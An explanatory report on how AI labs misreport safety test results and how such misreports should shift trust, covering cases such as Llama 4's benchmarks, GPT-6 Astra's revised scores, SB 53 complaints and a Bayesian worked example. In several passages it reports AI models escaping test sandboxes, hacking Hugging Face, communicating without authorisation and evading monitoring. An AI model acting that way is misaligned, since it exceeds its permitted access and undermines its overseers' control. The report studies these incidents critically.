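# How misreporting by AI labs affects public and researcher trust in safety research

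## What counts as misreporting a safety result, and whose trust is at stake?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They test their own models for dangers, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and publish what they find. A lab misreports a safety result when its published account of a test, risk or incident leaves readers with a false belief, whether or not the lab intended to mislead them. The lab may have lied, picked its better results, left something out or let a mistake stand. Outsiders can check little of what labs publish, so when they discover a misreport, they also have reason to doubt the results they can't check.

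### What labs publish, and why outsiders take their word

The main document is the system card (some labs say model card), which a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers the usual topics. Based on capability tests in chemistry and biology, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions causes a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". The safeguards include automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The card also describes an incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity,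 in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment for the test, and read files outside it.

Labs set the thresholds for these ratings in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced its first model to reach that framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability and described the tighter protections it had added as a result. California's Senate Bill 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. A system card can serve as this summary.

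People outside the lab can check little of what these documents report. Before release, the lab keeps the model and the raw logs of every test on its own computers, and a test it chooses not to write up leaves no public trace. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. Labs also use models internally to automate AI research, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this use faces limited external oversight.

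Outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, narrow the gap somewhat by independently testing models or reviewing a lab's safety claims. Their access varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Evaluators often get only black-box access, information they cannot verify, and days instead of weeks to work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week.

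In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Labs that did share private material could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. According to the paper, readers can rarely tell from public documents whether the lab "softened or withheld" bad findings.

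A review by METR (2026), another outside evaluator, is an example of what evaluators can find with better access. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, and it shared non-public material with METR for a review of that section. METR judged the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was an internal survey on use of the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which a reader without the underlying responses would have had little chance of noticing.

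### Five ways to let a reader down

Take an invented lab that gives its new model 200 questions on handling dangerous viruses. Expert virologists get 40% of them right.

The model gets 52% and the lab prints 31%. This is a false statement, and the easy case.

In selective reporting, every published number is true, but the lab leaves out some results. For example, a lab might run a test in four formats, find that its model beats virologists in two of them, and report only the other two in the system card. The choice of format can change how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models the harder task of picking all the right answers,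 and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Those scores were misleading, but nothing in the episode suggests concealment, since OpenAI had named the format it used and SecureBio recommended the harder one only afterwards.

Omission is harder to define, since no report contains everything. The invented lab might leave the virus test out of its card, or publish it four months after release, when hospitals and ministries have already bought access. Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025, all fairly detailed for their time, against a reporting checklist. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving sample questions and stating concretely what result would have proved the lab's conclusion wrong. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025)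 objected in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies at the time reported tests from either before or after they added safeguards, but not both. The earlier tests measure what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards, while the later ones measure whether the safeguards work. A reader who sees only good results from the model with safeguards may think the model itself is harmless.

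It is probably fairest to call an omission misreporting when it would lead a reasonable reader to believe something false. It helps if the lab says it left something out. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as secrecy allows.

A lab can also misreport a result by honest mistake. Suppose a bug in the invented lab's marking script scores right answers as wrong, and the lab publishes 31% in good faith. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health-care test, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier card, which had listed one risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low", an error that made the model look more dangerous. An open correction ends the misreport, but if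 the invented lab finds its bug and leaves the 31% up, it is knowingly publishing a false number.

Openly breaking a safety promise is a breach of trust but not a misreport. Suppose a lab's safety framework promises outside virologists four weeks with the model before release, but the lab gives them one week and says so in the system card. People who relied on the promise now have grounds to trust the lab less, but nobody holds a false belief about a test, a risk or an incident. It would become a misreport if the lab wrote that the virologists had their four weeks. SB 53 similarly has one clause requiring large developers to comply with their frameworks and another forbidding materially false or misleading statements about that compliance.

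The legal ban is narrower than misreporting in the ordinary sense, because it exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis for the California Assembly lists this exemption among the changes to the bill. So a developer that reported results affected by the marking bug might mislead thousands of readers without breaking the law.

Outsiders can't tell from a wrong figure alone whether a bug produced it or a manager falsified it. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and they propose four levels of audit for AI companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, people who learn of a misreport will often have to guess whether it was deliberate.

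Incident reports raise a borderline case. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Suppose the invented lab reports that its model used deception to evade monitoring on one server, which is all that engineers have found in the logs by day 15. On day 40 they find three more servers. The first report was accurate as far as anyone knew, but incomplete. Saying "we have found one server so far" would have given readers a true belief, but "this happened on one server only" would have misled them if nobody had searched the rest. The law allows the lab to file an amended report but does not require it. These filings are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, so most people will know only what the lab chose to announce. If the lab never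 updates that announcement, it has misreported the incident, even though the announcement was defensible when it was made.

### Trust, and what earns it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This definition fits the reader of a system card rather well.

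The definition also doesn't count cooperation or predictability alone as trust. People cooperate with partners they distrust when someone will punish cheating or when they have no alternative. An employee may keep quiet about bad news because they know exactly how their boss would treat them for reporting it. A business that pays for a lab's model because it is the best on the market may not trust the lab's safety claims, so sales figures are weak evidence about trust.

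Mayer and colleagues divide the trustworthiness of the party being trusted into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a lab can be superb at building models but mediocre at measuring them. Benevolence is the wish to do right by the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles which that person finds acceptable, and one sign of it is whether actions match words. A company devoted to profit at any cost would lack integrity even if it acted consistently. Each quality comes in degrees, and a lab can have plenty of one and little of another.

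The marking bug counts against the invented lab's ability. The false 31% and the broken promise count against its integrity. Selective reporting also damages goodwill if the lab hid the two bad formats because it put a launch ahead of its readers' interests. How readily people forgive the lab may depend on which quality they think failed.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between two individuals, but a company of thousands has no single character. Its safety team may be more scrupulous than the executives who approve the team's text. The qualities in the model are also perceived ones, so people can distrust an honest lab, or trust a dishonest one for years. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have evidence of goodwill. Most members of the public never get past that stage with an AI lab, so by this reasoning a lie should damage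 their trust more than a blunder would. This prediction is deduced from a theory about colleagues and needs testing.

### Who trusts a lab, and for what

Few members of the public will read 200 pages of test results. The public relies on a looser belief that the product is reasonably safe and that the company would speak up if it were not.

Outside researchers build their own work on the particular numbers a lab reports, so they need to know that the lab tested the same model it released, tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and reported the runs that went badly. Brundage and colleagues observe that those who evaluate models also depend on the lab's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. This gives evaluators a reason to soften any doubts they raise.

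A lab's staff see more than any outsider, though seldom everything. They trust their employer to pass warnings on to decision-makers and not to punish whoever raised them. They no longer have to rely on trust alone, because the law now requires developers to set up a channel for employees to report serious dangers or violations anonymously, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Revisions to the bill removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

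Governments rely on labs for facts they cannot gather themselves. Every three months by default, large developers send California officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the officials have to decide how to respond. The British and American governments test some models before release, so they can check some of what labs tell them.

The same misreport can greatly reduce one group's trust in a lab without affecting another's. For example, a misconfigured benchmark may annoy researchers across the field but get no newspaper coverage.

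### When less trust is the right answer

A lab loses something when trust in it falls, but whether anyone else should regret this depends on how much trust the lab deserved. Brundage and colleagues aim for "well-calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable a company is. Mayer and colleagues describe people who err in both directions, some trusting blindly where most would agree they should not, and others refusing to trust whatever the circumstances.

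Suppose 80 of every 100 safety claims by the invented lab would survive a thorough audit, but its readers believe 95 would. If a misreport comes out and they lower their estimate to 80, they trust the lab less but are better informed. If they lower it to 30, they will start to dismiss true warnings. Nobody has such a count for a real lab, which seriously limits the evidence. A survey can show that trust fell after a scandal, but not whether it fell too far.

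Readers can distrust a report and still accept its conclusion. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

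## What have AI labs been shown, or accused, to have misreported?

The two best-established cases mainly concern performance, meaning how well a model does at mathematics, programming and other useful work. The safety cases mostly involve missing documents, incomplete accounts of incidents and disputed promises. None of the best-known cases involves a lab inventing a safety result. This pattern may only reflect what outsiders can check. Anyone can rerun performance tests on a released model, but many safety claims rest on unreleased models and private logs, so a lab that made its safety results look better than they were would be much harder to catch.

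### Llama 4

Meta released its main language model, Llama 4, in April 2025, along with its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Reports soon followed that Meta had taken scores from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Meta denied the reports, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, contradicted the denial as he was leaving to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

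Reporting different versions' scores under one name misleads people even if each score was measured honestly. Suppose version A of a model scores 80 on conversation and 50 on mathematics, while version B scores 55 and 75. A company that reports 80 and 75 under one name is describing a model that doesn't exist, and a customer who downloads version A for its mathematics will get a model that scores 50 rather than 75.

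LeCun's statement is the closest thing to a confession in any of these cases, but it did not come from Meta. LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms, and in the same interview he called his new boss inexperienced. But he had little to gain from confirming this story, and it matched what outsiders had reported at the time of release.

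According to LeCun, the scores also made Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distrust the team. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the entire generative-AI organisation, which presumably included people who had never worked on the benchmarks. Many staff left, and LeCun expected more to follow. In June 2025, two months after the release, Meta hired Alexandr Wang from Scale AI as part of a $14 billion deal, and he now runs a new lab for its most advanced models. Llama 4 had also flopped, so it is hard to say how much of the upheaval was punishment for the scores and how much was disappointment with the model.

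### The Astra figures

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post that compared its scores with those of other models. The company published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini confirmed the changes by comparing copies saved by an internet archive with the live page, but OpenAI's reasons for making them are disputed.

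Some of the changes made Astra look better. Its reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2%, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra's reported rate therefore went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. By the following evening OpenAI had restored both original numbers. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Astra's reported score stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Astra's lead therefore went from about 10 points to about 20, and then to about 15.

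Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. OpenAI raised the score of Sol, an older model, from 5.5% to 11.5% on an in-house version of ExploitBench, a hacking test. It later said it might restore the 5.5% score because the higher one came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy for Sol. Two Anthropic models' scores also rose by between one and two points on a health-care test.

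OpenAI said that scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available models could do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, since labs are often still adjusting the test set-up in the last days before a launch. But he wanted labs to say what had changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

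Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They pointed out that a lab can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions and that this helps its marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card gave almost no detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions, which would help readers judge OpenAI's explanation. If the test had 100 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers, which chance could easily explain. With 10,000 questions, it would be 220 answers, too many for chance to explain.

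A change of set-up can affect a model's score far more than luck does. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra independently. Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during a task) and 63% with the standard one. OpenAI's post gave 99.99%, with a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort" and further caveats in footnotes, so the company can fairly say it warned people. But someone who read only the headline number would have overestimated Astra's score with the standard harness by about 37 points.

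OpenAI also changed its explanation for withdrawing the post. It first told Fortune, the magazine Forlini writes for, that its publishing software had a bug, and then that there had been an internet outage. Finally it said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the scores. A press officer may have passed on the engineers' early guesses. A wrong explanation for a missing web page gives people a reason to doubt the company's explanation of the scores too, even though it is not a misreport of a test.

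The Astra case is almost entirely about performance. The hacking scores are the exception, because hacking ability is also a danger that labs test for.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but did not publish a system card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three occasions when the company had promised this kind of disclosure. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish a report, including tests for dangerous capabilities, for every major public model more powerful than the existing best. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

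On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a report a week later. When asked, it also did not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, though it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. The Gemini report that Reed and colleagues later compared with two other labs' reports came out on June 27, about three months after the launch.

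Nobody has shown that Google said anything false about Gemini's safety, and anyone who looked for the report could see that it was missing, so this was closer to a broken promise than a misreport. The omission could still have misled a customer who knew about the White House pledge and assumed that Google had kept it.

OpenAI also published a system card late, weeks after releasing its Deep Research product earlier that year. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that the delays were especially disappointing because the companies had made these commitments voluntarily. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, attributed the delays to the pressure to be first.

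All of Google's promises were voluntary. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same delay could bring a fine.

### Incidents that labs had not counted, or not announced

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three security incidents involving its models. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic missed it for about three months.

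US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August to ask for the logs and for answers to a list of questions. Anthropic replied on August 24 but did not release the logs. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He still wanted to know which models, tests and months the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked again how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised computing environment.

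A count like Anthropic's can be accurate for the runs searched but too low for all runs. Anthropic's count was three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,002. If a lab had another million similar runs it hadn't searched, the same rate would imply about 21 more incidents. The rate in unsearched runs could be higher or lower, so it matters which runs the search covered.

The search method also affects what a review finds. Anthropic reviewed transcripts, which include what the model wrote as it worked. In one incident, by the company's account, its Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A reviewer who reads only the transcript might make the same mistake. Casar therefore asked whether anyone had collected and checked the network logs, which would show traffic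 leaving the test environment even if the model had treated the environment as a simulation.

Anthropic promised to investigate further and to work with METR on an independent review. It also said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the complaint, the state said OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had announced and more than outside researchers had found.

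Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could be misread as 80 attacks on other companies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed them as separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the state complains that it can't tell because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

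OpenAI's earlier, shorter list would be a misreport if the company presented it as complete.

The California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also makes a more direct accusation. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI conceded part of the factual background in an August technical report, acknowledging that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May and that the significance of this was not reported to more senior staff. No court has ruled on whether the company's assurances were misleading.

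OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

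Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that labs across the industry have often announced breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On September 16 OpenAI published new rules for announcing such incidents, saying it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain".

SB 53 did not require OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to report the breakouts they disclosed that summer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent can steal another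 company's data without meeting either condition. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

### The Midas Project's complaints under SB 53

Besides banning misleading statements about compliance with safety frameworks, SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban would not normally cover inflated mathematics scores, so it would have done little about Llama 4.

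Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from a proposed $10 million in the same round of changes that added the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For a company just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer, one maximum fine would be about 0.2% of revenue.

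The first public accusation under the law came within weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

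OpenAI disputed this reading. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

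Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he was not neutral, though he may know the law better than most.

OpenAI had set out its interpretation in the system card, which makes the case look more like a dispute over a promise than an attempt to hide missing safeguards. Under SB 53, however, a company that breaks its framework and says it complied has also made a false statement. The law's good-faith exception would help OpenAI against a charge of making a false statement if its reading was honest and reasonable. But the exception covers only statements, so it would not help against a charge of failing to follow the framework, which the law penalises separately.

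The complaint has led to no known ruling or fine. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither claim was brought directly under SB 53.

In the meantime the Midas Project had made a second complaint, which is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. The company said in it that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three releases contained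 no tiers. These releases were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work. It had assessed the models under that framework and put Astra in the highest category for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers of the Astra card would not have found a rating for that danger, which had been in the news since July. The absence of the tiers is on record, but only a court could decide whether it broke the law.

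### Conclusions that the published results don't support

A lab can also publish accurate results but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. This differs from misreporting because an expert who reads the whole document can spot the error. But most people read only the conclusion, so they may still come away with a false belief.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, the point where a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. But OpenAI concluded that o3 fell just short of giving novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. It didn't explain how the scores led to that conclusion,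 or what score would have changed it.

The Gemini report had a similar gap. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in this area, and compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

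Google may still have been right, because a model can beat virologists at multiple-choice questions and be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended the labs' high thresholds on similar grounds, saying that current tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real work requires. But Google did not make that argument in its report, and readers without the experts' scores would not have known that Google needed one.

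The labs also differed in how much they explained. The best-described test in the Gemini report met only 5 of the 19 applicable items on the checklist Reed and colleagues used, counting partial passes. The best-described test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies had a chance to object, though Reed and colleagues accept that some of the scoring was subjective. These reports were among the more detailed of the time, so the average lab probably explained less.

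Stein-Perlman also accused labs of underestimating their models through poor elicitation, meaning that they fail to draw out everything a model can do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of this kind, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. When outside researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

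Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked, because labs publish too little for a systematic comparison. In the Meta example, the evidence was bad but the conclusion was correct, since the model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities.

Most of this looks like haste or a lack of skill, and none of it requires dishonesty. It begins to become misreporting when a lab leaves out a weakness it knows about. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that it considered one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic used the benchmark again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning, and said only that the models were below the threshold. There may have been a good reason for this, but someone who read only the Claude 4 card would have trusted the test more than Anthropic recently had.

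These reviews describe the reports of spring 2025, and some of the labs' claims have changed since. In system cards from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accept that their strongest models have some dangerous abilities. For those abilities, the labs now have to show that their safeguards work, rather than that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Testing the model's abilities isn't enough to show that the safeguards work.

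The older problem also persists. In its review of Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again found a conclusion that the lab's own evidence did not support. In September 2026, Reuel and Hardy could not find how many questions Astra's hallucination benchmark contained, although the number of questions in a test is among the simplest items on the 2025 checklist. SB 53 is unlikely to fix this because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

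## How much should one misreport lower confidence in a lab's other results, and how much do researchers discount them?

When a lab publishes a false safety result, readers learn about the lab as well as the model. How much they should discount the lab's other results depends mainly on how much more often unreliable labs make such errors than careful labs do. The studies of how experts actually react come from medicine and academic science, where people face a similar problem.

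### A worked example

Suppose that labs are either careful or unreliable, and that 20% of new models are unsafe. A careful lab calls an unsafe model safe 5% of the time, and an unreliable lab does so 80% of the time. Both call a safe model safe 95% of the time. A reader is 90% sure that the lab she is dealing with is careful.

She can work out how much to trust a "safe" report by imagining 1,000 models that fit this description. Of the 800 safe models, the labs correctly call 760 safe. Careful labs made 180 of the 200 unsafe models and wrongly call 9 of them safe. Unreliable labs made the other 20 and wrongly call 16 of them safe. Of the 785 "safe" reports, 25 are false, so a "safe" report lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 3.2%.

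Then she learns that one of the lab's earlier "safe" reports was false. Careful labs produced only 9 of the 25 false reports, so her confidence that this lab is careful should fall from 90% to 36%. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

She now has to recalculate the risk for the lab's next model. Out of 200 unsafe models, she should expect 72 to come from careful labs, which miss 3.6 of them, and 128 from unreliable labs, which miss 102.4. That gives 106 false "safe" reports alongside the same 760 correct ones, so a model reported safe has a 12.2% chance of being dangerous. One misreport has nearly quadrupled the risk she should assign to the next model, but a "safe" report still lowers her estimate from the 20% she would assume without one.

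It also matters who found the error. Suppose careful labs disclose 80% of their own false reports and unreliable labs disclose 10%. Of the 25 false reports, careful labs would then disclose 7.2 and unreliable labs 1.6, so a lab that owns up has an 82% chance of being careful. That leaves 1.8 reports from careful labs and 14.4 from unreliable ones for outsiders to expose, and a lab that outsiders expose has only an 11% chance of being careful. (This assumes that outsiders are equally good at catching both kinds.)

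| What the reader knows | Chance that the lab is careful | Chance that the next model it calls safe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No misreport | 90% | 3.2% |
| One false report, but not who found it | 36% | 12.2% |
| One false report, which the lab disclosed | 82% | 4.7% |
| One false report, which outsiders exposed | 11% | 15.9% |

Disclosing an error still lowers trust in the lab, because 4.7% is more than 3.2%. The benefit of disclosing it would disappear if unreliable labs noticed that benefit and began to disclose 80% of their errors too. A disclosure would then no longer help the reader tell the two kinds of lab apart, and she would be back at 12.2% whoever found the error. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people reward a lab for correcting itself.

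The result depends heavily on how often unreliable labs call an unsafe model safe. Suppose they do so 20% of the time instead of 80%, and everything else stays the same. After the first "safe" report, the chance that the model is unsafe is then 1.7%, and discovering that a report was false raises the figure for the next model only to 2.5%. The false report is weaker evidence that the lab is unreliable, because unreliable labs now miss unsafe models only four times as often as careful ones, instead of sixteen times. This is one reason to treat a bug in a marking script differently from a score that a manager made up. Careful labs have bugs too, but it is hard to imagine one inventing a result.

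Readers should also discount an unreliable lab's reassurances more than its warnings. Suppose a lab is known to call 80% of dangerous models safe. When it calls a model safe, the chance of danger falls only from 20% to 17%, so the report is almost uninformative. But when it calls a model unsafe, the chance rises from 20% to 50%, because unreliable labs rarely raise the alarm and are no more likely than careful labs to call a safe model unsafe. Someone who responded to a scandal by ignoring everything the lab published would miss warnings that are still quite informative.

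A lab's reliability can vary across its work, so how much one false result should lower confidence in the others depends on how the error happened. If a faulty marking script caused it, other tests that used the script are also in doubt, but an incident report by a different team is largely unaffected. If an executive removed bad results before publication, everything that executive approved is in doubt. Labs don't always explain how an error happened, so readers may not know which other results to discount.

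### Reading silence

The example covers false statements, but a lab can also leave out a bad result. According to a well-known argument in economics, this shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both made the argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of what they sell better than their customers do.

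In a simple example, five labs have models that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, where higher is safer. Each lab can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If all five kept quiet, readers would assume that each had the average score, 50, so the labs with 90 and 70 publish. The average among the remaining three is now 30, so the lab with 50 publishes as well. The last two labs average 20, so the lab with 30 also publishes. Only the worst lab is still quiet, and readers can work out its score from its silence.

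If this argument held for AI, labs would disclose test results without a law requiring it. It holds only if readers know the lab ran the test. A reader who sees no virology score in a system card may not know whether the result was bad, the lab had no time to run the test, or the lab never thought of it. Publishing must also do the lab no harm, but labs have trade secrets and security details to protect. Finally, the argument assumes that readers will think the worst of a lab that doesn't publish a result.

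*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that last assumption with a simple game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. How much senders withheld closely tracked what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

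Suppose readers in the five-lab example keep assuming that a silent lab scores 50. The labs with 30 and 10 then have no reason to publish, and readers overestimate them by 30 points on average, even though nobody has lied.

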